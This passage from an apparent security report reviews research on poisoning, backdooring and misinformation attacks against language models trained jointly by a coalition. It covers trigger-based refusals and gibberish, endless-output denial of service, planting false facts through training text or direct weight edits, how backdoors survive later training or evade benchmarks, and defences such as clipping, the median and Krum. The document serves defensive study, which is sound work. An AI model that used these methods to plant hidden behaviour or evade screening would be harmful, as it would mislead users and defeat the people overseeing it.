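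In the Llama 2 and Alpaca runs, the worst-affected honest member refused hardly more often during the first twelve rounds than it would have without an attacker. Its refusal rate then rose steeply. The weights had presumably been shifting all along, but each request ends in either an answer or a refusal, so a growing tendency to refuse doesn't show until it is strong enough to turn answers into refusals. Biswas and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the first twelve rounds, even though they knew the trigger and tested it every round. A coalition that didn't know the trigger would have missed the later rise too.

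Routine quality measurements would not have revealed the poisoning. In the same runs, the final loss on ordinary test examples was 1.236 with the attacker present and 1.239 when the researchers, who knew which participant was the attacker, excluded it, so the poisoned network scored very slightly better.

A user who did encounter the trigger might still not suspect sabotage, because developers train models to decline some requests and the planted reply was a polite statement that the assistant was unable to follow the instruction. Biswas and colleagues describe the result as a denial of service on a topic the attacker chooses. If the trigger were the name of a ship class, an analyst could well assume that one nation's classification rules prevented an answer, and look elsewhere. To identify the trigger, someone would have to collect refused prompts from many users and find the word they shared,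 which could take months if the word is rare.

Without a central server, each member also ends up with a slightly different model, so an analyst in one capital may report a refusal that colleagues in another can't reproduce. A central server sends everyone the same weights, so one careful tester's results apply to every member.

The experiment fairly closely resembles a coalition in the size of its models and its use of adapters, but it used public instructions and a sparse network of sixteen. The results also come from a network with no screening. When neighbours questioned each adapter and voted on whether to accept it, the refusal rate stayed at about 2 per cent or less.

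### Gibberish on a trigger

Unlike a refusal, gibberish can't be mistaken for caution, so the first user who types the trigger will see that the model is broken. The attack may therefore work only once before the coalition withdraws the model, but that could be enough for an attacker who wants planners to lose their tool on a particular day. Until someone types the trigger, the backdoor is as hard to detect as one that causes refusals.

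Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how many poisoned documents an attack needs. Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an enormous amount of writing for a large model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger followed by random tokens. They also tried some other amounts of clean text and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

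To measure the attack's success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable degradation. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, when the increase at the end of training was more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The smallest model was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text, yet poisoning it took about as many documents.

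This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger, which is why rare inputs are easy targets in general. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. They took a half-trained public model of 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the training data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The number also mattered most when they fine-tuned a Llama model of 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even though they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. These tests are closer to a coalition's situation, since its members would probably start from an existing model, as the Sandia team did.

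These results all come from pooled training, where every poisoned document acts directly on the shared model. In averaged training, one member's documents affect only that member's copy, and merging the copies then reduces the effect. If the effects simply add up, a member whose copy makes up a fifth of the average would need about 1,250 documents instead of 250 to have the same effect, and a government could produce that many in an afternoon.

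But the effects may not add up. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each training step, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive poisoned steps. In a coalition, those steps would happen in one member's copy, and the merge at the end of each round would interrupt them. These results don't show how many poisoned documents would be needed in averaged training, and 250 in a single member's archive may well be too few.

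The results undermine the argument that a few bad files pose little risk to a coalition with a huge amount of honest text. They also apply almost directly if the bad files are in a public source that every member trains on, because averaging doesn't dilute poison that all members share.

### Output that does not stop

A language model generates one token at a time and stops when it produces a token that marks the end. Each token takes computing time, so a model that fails to produce the end marker occupies a processor until it reaches a preset limit. In NIST's terms, this is an availability breakdown, even though the model's ordinary answers are still good.

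In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced. They first tried to get long outputs by asking for them. They gave seven models 125 requests for enormous lists, articles and repetitions, but the answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. They traced this to fine-tuning, because models rarely write much more than the longest answer in their fine-tuning examples.

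They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train the two models on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long answer, for less than a dollar. When asked to repeat something, the models now produced answers that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. After fine-tuning on ten clean examples, the answers had averaged 489 tokens for GPT-4o and 584 for the smaller model. On ordinary questions, quality scores and answer lengths hardly changed, so a general test would not have revealed the tampering.

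That version works only if a user asks for repetition, which few analysts do. Gao and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls the training and can tie the endless output to a trigger, which is closer to a coalition member's position. They extended the attack to agents, programs in which a language model operates other software. When triggered, such an agent got stuck in a loop or kept repeating the same action.

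Even rare triggers could slow the system considerably. If an ordinary answer takes 320 tokens and one request in a hundred runs to 16,384, the total output rises by half. A data centre might absorb that, but a headquarters with a few processors would soon have a queue. The user who asked the question would notice first, then those waiting behind, and the operators would see the increased load. They could make the system usable again within minutes by setting a lower length limit, although this would also cut off legitimate long reports and leave the fault in the weights. Runaway output is probably the easiest form of disruption to contain, unless it happens while an agent is in the middle of a task.

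### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker who damages the whole model is certain to disrupt it, but only briefly, because the members will see its scores fall and return to the last good version. If they save the shared model after every round, they lose little work. Each discarded round would waste about three and a half hours at the pace of the Sandia team's 8-billion-weight run. An attacker who did this repeatedly could still stall the project and make the members suspect one another, but each attempt would give them more evidence about who was responsible.

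Narrow damage can go undetected in every routine test, but the attacker can't be sure when, or whether, it will take effect. Users may never type the trigger, or may type it too early, in an exercise when nothing is at stake. The attacker can reduce that risk by choosing a topic that is bound to come up in a crisis but seldom comes up before one. The coalition would then discover the fault during the crisis, when it most needed an answer and had the least time to investigate.

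Restoring an earlier version of the weights is also less reliable against narrow damage. In the network of sixteen, refusals became frequent only after about twelve rounds, but the attacker had been sending its backdoored adapter since the first round. A coalition that restored the weights from round eleven would get a model that passed its tests but already contained much of the backdoor.

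## How can poisoned weights spread false information?

A false answer reads as fluently as a true one, so the user may act on it and never learn that it was wrong. A refusal or gibberish would give the user some sign of trouble.

A malicious member can try to spread misinformation in three ways. The model may give a false answer to everyone who asks about a topic. It may give the false answer only when the question contains a trigger, and the correct answer otherwise. Or it may slant its answers through tone, emphasis or omission, even if no single sentence is false.

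Suppose one member wants the coalition's model to give the opening year of the Varley Bridge, an invented example, as 1913 instead of 1931. If the model gives everyone the wrong year, it misleads the most people, but any of them could catch the error with a reference book. If it gives the wrong year only when a trigger phrase appears, a colleague who words the question differently will probably get 1931 and may assume the discrepancy is random. A slanted model would give the right year but always mention a fatal accident during construction and omit the later repairs, so that readers came to think the bridge was unsafe. Checking a reference book would do little to reveal the slant, because every sentence would be accurate.

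A model that distorts an adversary's profile, one of the harms Lee and colleagues fear, could be an example of this sort of slant. Slant can also depend on a trigger, as with the backdoors in *FedGraph* that make the model's tone negative.

### Why a general test misses a wrong date

Developers often test models with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Even if one question asked about the Varley Bridge, the wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.007 percentage points.

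Perplexity barely changes either. If a clean text of a million tokens mentions the opening year once, and the model's probability for the right year falls from 0.5 to 0.001, perplexity rises by about 0.0006 per cent because it averages over all the tokens.

Someone who already suspected the bridge could find the change in minutes with questions like these:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer if the planted date has taken hold |
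|---|---|---|
| In which year did the Varley Bridge open? | 1931 | 1913 |
| When did it turn fifty? | 1981 | 1963 |
| Could a lorry have crossed it in 1920? | No | Yes |
| Which bridge opened at Varley in 1931? | The Varley Bridge | Some other bridge, or none |
| When did the next bridge downstream open? | 1950 | 1950 |

A model may get the first question wrong and the third one right if training has changed how it completes one sentence but not much else. The last question tests whether the model also gets related facts wrong. The hard part is thinking to ask about the bridge, because a coalition's model will contain millions of facts that somebody might want to change.

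### Training on text that asserts the claim

The simplest way to plant the false date is to train on documents that state it. Their effect depends mainly on how many true documents the coalition has about the same bridge, and much less on how many it has about other things.

The best-known experiment on using poisoned models to spread false information appeared in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University. According to the technology site TechSpot, they started from The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The collection mentioned these topics over 14 million times, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and used it to replace 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one field. Models trained on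 the altered collections gave more false answers on the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The team then lowered the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001 per cent, and over 7 per cent of the model's answers still contained something incorrect. TechSpot doesn't give the rate for a clean model, so this figure is hard to interpret, but NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, describes the increase in risk at this level as significant.

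Five standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models did about as well on them as the clean ones. The team had more success comparing the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships.

For a 70-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that a similar attack would need 40,000 articles, costing less than 100 dollars to generate. This is 0.001 per cent of the text if each article has about 500 tokens. It is also far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish trigger. The two studies measured dose differently, but one would expect the medical attack to need more documents, because false medical claims compete with a great deal of clean text about medicine, while a made-up trigger has no such competition.

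In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied a situation closer to a coalition's, in which a trained model keeps learning from new text. They paired facts with false counterparts and varied the proportion of the two. When at least half of the material was false, more than 55 per cent of the model's responses switched abruptly from the correct claim to the false one. Overall performance held up, although some commonsense reasoning got worse.

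They call this level of poisoning moderate, but a member of a five-state coalition would not reach it on a subject that all five write about equally, because it would supply only a fifth of the documents. If only that member has documents on a subject, it supplies all of them, however small its archive. The false beliefs also carried over imperfectly from one language to another, so analysts from two allied countries could ask the same weights the same question in their own languages and get different answers.

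The member can also plant the false text outside its own archive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, conclude that attackers can get text into web-based training collections through public discussion pages. They stress that crawling and filtering will discard some of it, so an attacker can't assume its posts will be used. Text that gets through would reach every member that trains on the same collection.

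Beliefs planted during a model's initial training can survive later tuning, according to research summarised in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025).

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most of these studies only asked the model about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also measured what happened when a decision depended on the answer. They trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion weights, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered fact. For comparison, they trained copies of each model on matching statements that gave the true capital.

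The decision was a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. Its only clues were the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities. The program could still identify the capital if one answer was wrong. The model was not trained on the game or told that its answers fed a decision.

When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. In the game, the program picked the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the truthfully trained copies. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 2.7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the truthful copy. The falsehood therefore affected decisions much less than the direct tests suggested.

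The program could also pick wrong cards other than the false one. With Gemma-2-9B, correct choices fell from 88 to 62 per cent, but the false capital accounted for only about ten points of that loss. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program can choose a third city. An investigator who looked only for the attacker's preferred answer would miss most of this damage.

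A model that answers a direct question correctly can still choose the false answer in a game. In tests with half as many false statements, the smallest model still scored the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, though the gap had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice into the false capital. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in only about three games.

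Tian and Rizoiu also ran MMLU on Qwen3.5-9B after training it separately on false statements. The model scored 4.39 points below the original, but the difference between it and a copy trained on true statements was only 0.31 points, small enough to be chance. Training on a second falsehood, about the spleen, lowered the score by 8.0 points, only 0.2 more than training on the truthful version. A coalition might well notice drops of this size but could reasonably blame them on the training itself, since models often lose some general ability when they learn narrow new material.

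### A slant taken from real posts

The false capitals are simple factual errors. The best evidence on slanted information comes from the same paper's experiment with real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported that 183 people faced legal action of some kind, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

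Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. In each case, 100 such passages made up 1.76 per cent of the training text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, giving twelve prompts to three copies trained on each kind of text. Mentions of arrests for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 after corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to the ten prompts that did not refer to arson. The claim appeared in seven of those models' nine public briefings.

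The arson story appeared in answers even without the inflated count of 183. Some answers mentioned arrests but gave no number, and the misleading wording still produced such answers when the researchers put the true figure of 24 into the training text. A briefing that mentions arrests for arson can mislead without containing a false sentence, because police did charge some people but their figures don't support giving arson so much prominence. A fact-checker who searched the answers for "183" would miss many of the misleading ones.

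The sample is small, and the three copies varied a lot, with 2, 5 and 8 mentions out of twelve. Even so, ordinary training on one-sided text was enough to produce slant, so no special technique seems necessary. A coalition member could supply such text sincerely if its own press or intelligence service believed it.

### Editing the association in the weights

An attacker can also skip the documents and change the weights that store a fact. Part of each transformer layer works somewhat like a lookup table. The words "the Varley Bridge" produce a list of numbers called a key, and a weight matrix *W* turns that key into another list, the value, which makes some next words likelier than others. With a key *k*, the value is

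*v* = *Wk*

and in the honest model this value favours 1931. Rank-one editing adds to *W* a matrix built from just two lists of numbers, *u* and *q*:

*W*(new) = *W* + *uq*ᵀ

For any key *k*, the edit adds *u* multiplied by *q*·*k* to the old value, where *q*·*k* is a number that measures how closely *k* matches *q*. If *q*·*k* is 1 for the Varley Bridge, its value shifts by the whole of *u*, towards 1913. If *q*·*k* is 0.01 for another subject, its value shifts by a hundredth as much. The edit changes every number in the matrix but has a large effect only on inputs that resemble the bridge.

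The first widely noticed demonstration came in 2023 from the French company Mithril Security. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but didn't mention the false fact.

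As evidence of stealth, Huynh and Hardouin reported that the original and edited models differed by only 0.1 per cent in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. ToxiGen tests for toxic language, so an error about the moon landing would be unlikely to affect the score. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a product that certifies where a model came from. Their demonstration still proves that the edit was possible, but it shows little about how well a serious test would detect it.

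In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues tested the idea much more thoroughly. They prepared 1,025 false biomedical claims, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar (it treats high blood sugar), and edited them into four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights each. Each edit changed a single matrix, about 1.1 per cent of the model's weights. GPT-4o wrote the test prompts, and a doctor inspected 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended claim.

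After an edit, the model's probability for the correct completion fell and its probability for the false one rose, including when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The false claim also affected free text. A model edited to say that aspirin treats cancer wrote more about genes, cells and chemotherapy when discussing aspirin. Perplexity didn't change, but the researchers appear to have measured the effect of each of the 1,025 falsehoods separately, and the bridge calculation shows why a single false fact has so little effect on perplexity.

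Han and colleagues also compared editing with training on the same false statements. Editing planted the claim more reliably, carried it over better to related questions and disturbed unrelated answers less. In another test, they wrote 1,048 false statements tied to questions from the US medical licensing exam. A Llama 3 model altered with these statements gave a different answer from the original model on 36 per cent of the questions. This figure includes any changed answer, so the model may have given the planted answer less often.

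### When other members average the weights

In every experiment so far in this section, one party trained or edited the whole model, and nobody averaged the result with honest weights. The evidence therefore applies most directly to the model a coalition starts from. If somebody has already edited that model, whether it is an open model or one that a member supplied, all the members inherit the falsehood at full strength. The host of the aggregation server could do something similar by editing the merged model before sending it out.

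Applying these results to an ordinary member of a coalition requires inference. If one of five equal members edits the bridge's date in its own copy, averaging divides the edit by five, so the merged value for the bridge moves only a fifth of the way towards 1913. This may not be enough to change the answer if the model gave 1931 a high probability. If the member makes a fresh edit in every round, each merge closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after eight rounds the value has moved 83 per cent of the way (1 − 0.8⁸). The calculation assumes that no other member trains on accurate documents about the bridge.

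This kind of edit is also possible with adapters, because the product *BA* can hold a rank-one change, provided the coalition has attached an adapter to the matrix being edited. Averaging the *A* and *B* matrices separately would distort the edit and might spoil it, but any protection this gives is accidental.

Two experiments with joint training come close to answering this question. Zhao, Hu and Liu's study of dilution used factual questions and a trigger. *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measured slant. Three members jointly trained four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights for five rounds. Honest members used ordinary instructions and answers, while biased members used answers containing stereotypes about gender, race, religion and similar attributes.

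They measured bias with two public tests. One, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair. An unbiased model would do so half the time, so the score is the distance from 50 per cent. The table gives these scores for plain averaging.

| Model | Before joint training | No biased member | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
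| Llama 3 8B | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 |

One biased member raised the score by 2 to 3 points compared with an all-honest group. The researchers also tried two other joint training methods. FedProx discourages each member from moving far from the shared model, and FedAdam has the server adjust its step sizes according to earlier updates. Across all four models, both tests and all three methods, one biased member raised the score by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Because the score rose in every case, the effect is probably real, but it is small.

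Oddly, one biased member did more harm than three in every row of the table. The researchers suggest that this is because the model is poor at reconciling conflicting material. They may be right, but each figure is an average of only three runs, and something other than the amount of biased text evidently has an effect of similar size.

They recommend FedAdam for applications where bias matters. With one biased member, FedAdam's CrowS-Pairs scores were slightly lower than those of plain averaging, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. They also report that bias was 5 to 7 per cent higher when every member held a mixture of biased and neutral text than when the biased text was confined to particular members. Their FedAdam figures show the opposite in all sixteen comparisons, so a coalition shouldn't rely on that finding.

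The training slightly shifted a stereotype, which is a broad tendency the original models already had, whereas a date is a single association that either changes or doesn't. The AAAI results therefore can't be converted into a probability that the shared model will output 1913. They do suggest that one member in three can slightly shift the model's general tendencies just by training on its own text.

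Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *SafeLM*, claim to protect federated language models against misinformation, but they use the word to mean hallucination, errors a model makes without anyone having planted them. Their full system raised accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, from 31 to 46 per cent. In news summaries, it reduced the share of invented claims from 34.7 to 20.5 per cent. Their separate security test used a backdoor with a fixed trigger. None of these tests included a false claim that a malicious member had trained into the model.

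One component of SafeLM checks each generated statement against a collection of trusted documents. It might catch the wrong date for the Varley Bridge if the collection contained the right one. The collection would contain nothing to contradict a falsehood on a subject that only the attacker has written about.

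## Does the tampering survive further training?

Training on honest data can overwrite a harmful change, but it mainly alters behaviour that the data cover, so a backdoor or planted falsehood outside that coverage may last a long time. A member that stays in the coalition can also renew its change every round. Once the coalition freezes and deploys its model, training stops and can no longer weaken the change.

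Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a simple formula for the effect of one honest training step. The backdoor loss, *L*, is lower the more probable the planted answer is when the trigger appears. A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. After one step on honest data,

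*L*(new) ≈ *L*(old) − *η*(*b*·*g*)

Here *b* is the gradient of the backdoor loss, *g* is the gradient of the loss on honest data, and *η* is the step size. The dot product *b*·*g* is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries.

Suppose a model has only two weights and *g* = (2, 0), so the honest data change only the first weight. If *b* = (0, 3), the product is 0 and the honest step leaves the backdoor as it was. If *b* = (−1, 3), the product is −2, so the backdoor loss rises by 2*η* and the backdoor weakens. If the product were positive, the honest step would strengthen the backdoor. The formula helps to explain why some backdoors fade faster than others, but it can't predict how much of a backdoor will remain after thousands of steps, because both gradients change during training.

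### Members who leave and members who stay

A simplified calculation shows how much it matters whether the attacker stays. Let *s* be the strength of a backdoor in the shared model, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a round of honest training leaves a fraction *r* of it. If a malicious member with share *p* returns a full-strength copy every round, then

*s*(new) = (1 − *p*)*rs* + *p*

In a coalition of five with *r* = 0.9, the backdoor has a strength of 0.2 after the first merge, and later merges raise it until it levels off at about 0.71. Even if honest training removes half of the backdoor every round, its strength levels off at 0.33.

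If the member leaves after one round, the initial 0.2 shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below 0.1 after seven. A member that replaced the whole shared model with an oversized update before leaving would start from 1, and 0.48 would remain after the same seven rounds. (These figures are not success rates.)

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measured how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. In a small model that predicted the next word, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 11 rounds, while one that changed only weights the honest participants rarely changed stayed above that level for 67 rounds. The attacker had taken part in at least 40 rounds before leaving, so a member that contributed only once would probably have less lasting effect.

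The experiments by Biswas and colleagues and by Zhao, Hu and Liu resemble a case where the attacker stays in the coalition, so neither study shows how fast a backdoor fades after the attacker leaves.

### A backdoor in the starting model

Zhan and colleagues tested a case similar to a coalition starting with a poisoned model. They used three Qwen models that worked as software-repair agents. Each had a backdoor that made it send a file of login details to an outside server when a trigger appeared in the code. The researchers trained the models for 3,000 steps on clean examples of successful repairs, then for 150 steps with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The table gives the backdoor's success rates on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

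| Model size | Before clean training | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Training on clean examples removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly affected the rest. But the reinforcement stage was much shorter, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is less effective at removing backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, had already found that backdoors for writing insecure code could survive reinforcement learning intended to make a model safe. They also found larger models more likely to keep their backdoors, a pattern that doesn't appear in the table.

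The largest model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. A coalition that could compare the two versions would have noticed the drop at once. The low survival rates, however, come from backdoors that were not prepared for later training. When Zhan and colleagues designed the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model to survive such training, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time after the clean examples and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. A government with its own computing centre could prepare a backdoor in a similar way before offering a model to its allies.

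Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that a rare-word trigger did not last better, even though honest text never contains it. They planted a backdoor in three small models that classified sentences as positive or negative. The backdoor made the model decline to answer when the input contained a few rare tokens. They also tested a backdoor edited directly into the weights. The table shows success rates before and after clean training on the same task.

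| Model | Rare tokens, before | Rare tokens, after | Edited weights, before | Edited weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 46% | 0% | 53% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 87% | 4% | 49% | 53% |

The rare-token backdoor almost vanished from the two larger models, although no clean example contained the trigger. Clean examples of the same task probably weakened the trigger's effect, as they seem to have done in the experiment by Zhao, Hu and Liu. A rare trigger therefore gives a backdoor limited protection if honest members train on the task the backdoor disrupts.

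The edited backdoor worked less often at first, but further training weakened it little or not at all in two of the three models. It still succeeded 51 to 55 per cent of the time after this training, which included mathematics and programming. This suggests that an edited fact, such as the false date for the Varley Bridge, could also last. But Cui and colleagues didn't test edited facts, and training documents with the right date would work against the false one.

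Measures that stop a model from forgetting useful skills can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues designed another backdoor to survive further training and planted it in the 1.5-billion-weight model. After training on mathematics and programming alone, the backdoor worked 67 per cent of the time. When they mixed in clean examples of the original task to keep the model good at it, the backdoor worked 100 per cent of the time.

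A backdoor that works perfectly at first may still fade quickly. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Some versions weakened faster than others, although all had worked almost perfectly at the start.

### Poison in the original training text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, studied poison that enters earlier, in the text from which a model first learns language. They trained models from scratch with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion weights. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison.

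The researchers then turned the models into chatbots using supervised training on example conversations and preference training, which used pairs of answers to teach the models to favour the better one. Both stages used clean data chosen to make the models helpful and safe.

The researchers tested four attack goals in separate models:

| Goal | Needs a trigger? | What remained after both stages |
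|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction: repeat private text from the prompt | Yes | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking: comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers, though the trigger often made answers incoherent |
| Belief manipulation: favour a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

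They called an attack persistent if its effect was still measurable after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model. For most goals, they had no success rate from before the chatbot training, so the results show that some of the effect remained but not how much was lost.

Denial of service left the clearest effect. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones. When the researchers repeated this attack with less poison, a rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and the attack still clearly survived at 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens out of 100 billion. They report no clear effect at 0.0001 per cent.

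The belief-manipulation poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two mountains is taller. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were always wrong. When the researchers asked new questions about the same comparisons, the poisoned chatbots favoured the planted answers more often than clean chatbots did. After both stages, one 7-billion-weight model still told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California, and gave wrong areas for both.

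The evidence that beliefs last is less direct than the evidence that gibberish does. The researchers measured a belief by comparing the probabilities of two prepared sentences, one for each side of the comparison, not by counting how often false claims appeared in ordinary answers. They also tested beliefs only at the 0.1 per cent rate, which averages at least a million tokens per comparison. A planted belief might not survive at the much lower rate that was enough for denial of service.

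Jailbreaking may have failed because the safety training covered the same kind of request. The models learned from safe answers to harmful questions, while general conversations rarely include questions about which of two states is larger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models, trained on only about a twentieth of the full text collection, were too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour. Either way, the result differs from the durable backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues planted after the initial training using large amounts of malicious data.

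This experiment resembles a coalition that starts from a poisoned public model and then trains it honestly. It is weaker evidence about a single member's update, because the experiment had no averaging to dilute the poison. A coalition's later training might include many documents on the subject of the falsehood, and the belief would then probably fade sooner than it did in these chatbots.

### Freezing and deploying the model

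*When the Aggregator Cheats*, the study of federated question answering, examines tampering just before release. Four members jointly trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer medical questions. The server that merged their updates then altered the final model so that it recommended a particular clinic to users who asked for one. The researchers tampered at the end because honest updates would probably have weakened anything planted earlier.

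The server could not see the members' questions, so it inferred likely words from their updates. Another language model used those words to write similar questions and answers for the server to train on. The altered model recommended the clinic in 95 per cent of triggered answers. Its ordinary answers scored 7.41 out of ten, compared with 7.69 for the untampered model. When the researchers used medical text written without clues from the members, the attack succeeded almost as often, but the score for ordinary answers fell to 4.67, a drop that users would probably notice.

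If the coalition froze this model, the success rate would stay at 95 per cent. Likewise, no honest training would follow a harmful update from an ordinary member in the last round, so a coalition has good reason to examine its final merges closely.

The researchers also tested what would happen if a member trained its own copy further on clean questions after receiving it:

| Local training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
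|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

Each step used five question-answer pairs, so the full 100 steps covered 500 pairs, a fifth of the number each member held.

The researchers attribute the decline to the trigger's meaning. Reworded requests for a clinic still produced the recommendation in 84 to 92 per cent of cases, so the model had learned to respond to an idea and not just to a fixed phrase. Honest medical conversations contain many related ideas, and training on them gradually changes how the model responds. This explanation may not apply when the trigger is a rare word.

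However, the researchers don't report testing a rare-word trigger under the same conditions, and clean training nearly eliminated such triggers from two of the models Cui and colleagues studied. How long a backdoor lasts probably depends on how closely the later training resembles the task the backdoor disrupts, as well as on how rare the trigger is.

Members of a coalition with a frozen model could therefore gain some protection by tuning their copies on their own records before use, though the protection would vary by member. A copy tuned on hospital records might lose a backdoor about clinics within a hundred steps, but the same tuning would probably do much less to a backdoor about submarines.

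## Can a poisoned update be caught before it is averaged in?

Leaving a harmful update out of the average is easier than removing its effects later, so a coalition has good reason to screen each update as it arrives. Screening works well against crude attacks but is much less reliable when there is one careful attacker among four honest members whose data differ from one another. Researchers have mostly tested screening on groups of ten or more.

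### Size limits, the median and Krum

The simplest defence limits the length of every update. If ‖Δ‖ is the length of an update and *C* is the limit, the server replaces the update with

Δ × min(1, *C*/‖Δ‖)

Norm clipping shrinks an update five times as long as the limit to a fifth of its length but keeps its direction. It stops a member from replacing the model in a single round, but not from sending small harmful updates in every round.

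Some systems also add random noise to weaken any harmful changes that remain. In one test in *FedGraph*, heavy noise eliminated all five backdoors, but the model then wrote nonsense. Lighter noise, adjusted to the size of the updates, left one backdoor working 87 per cent of the time.

The coordinate-wise median replaces averaging. For each weight, the server sorts the members' values and takes the middle one. Suppose four honest members send 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 for one weight, and a malicious fifth member sends −1.40. The average is −0.194, but the median is 0.10. Whatever the malicious member sends, the median stays between 0.10 and 0.11.

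Krum, the rule from Blanchard and colleagues that selects one update close to its neighbours, gives every update a score. With *n* members, of whom the server assumes that *f* are malicious,

score(*i*) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

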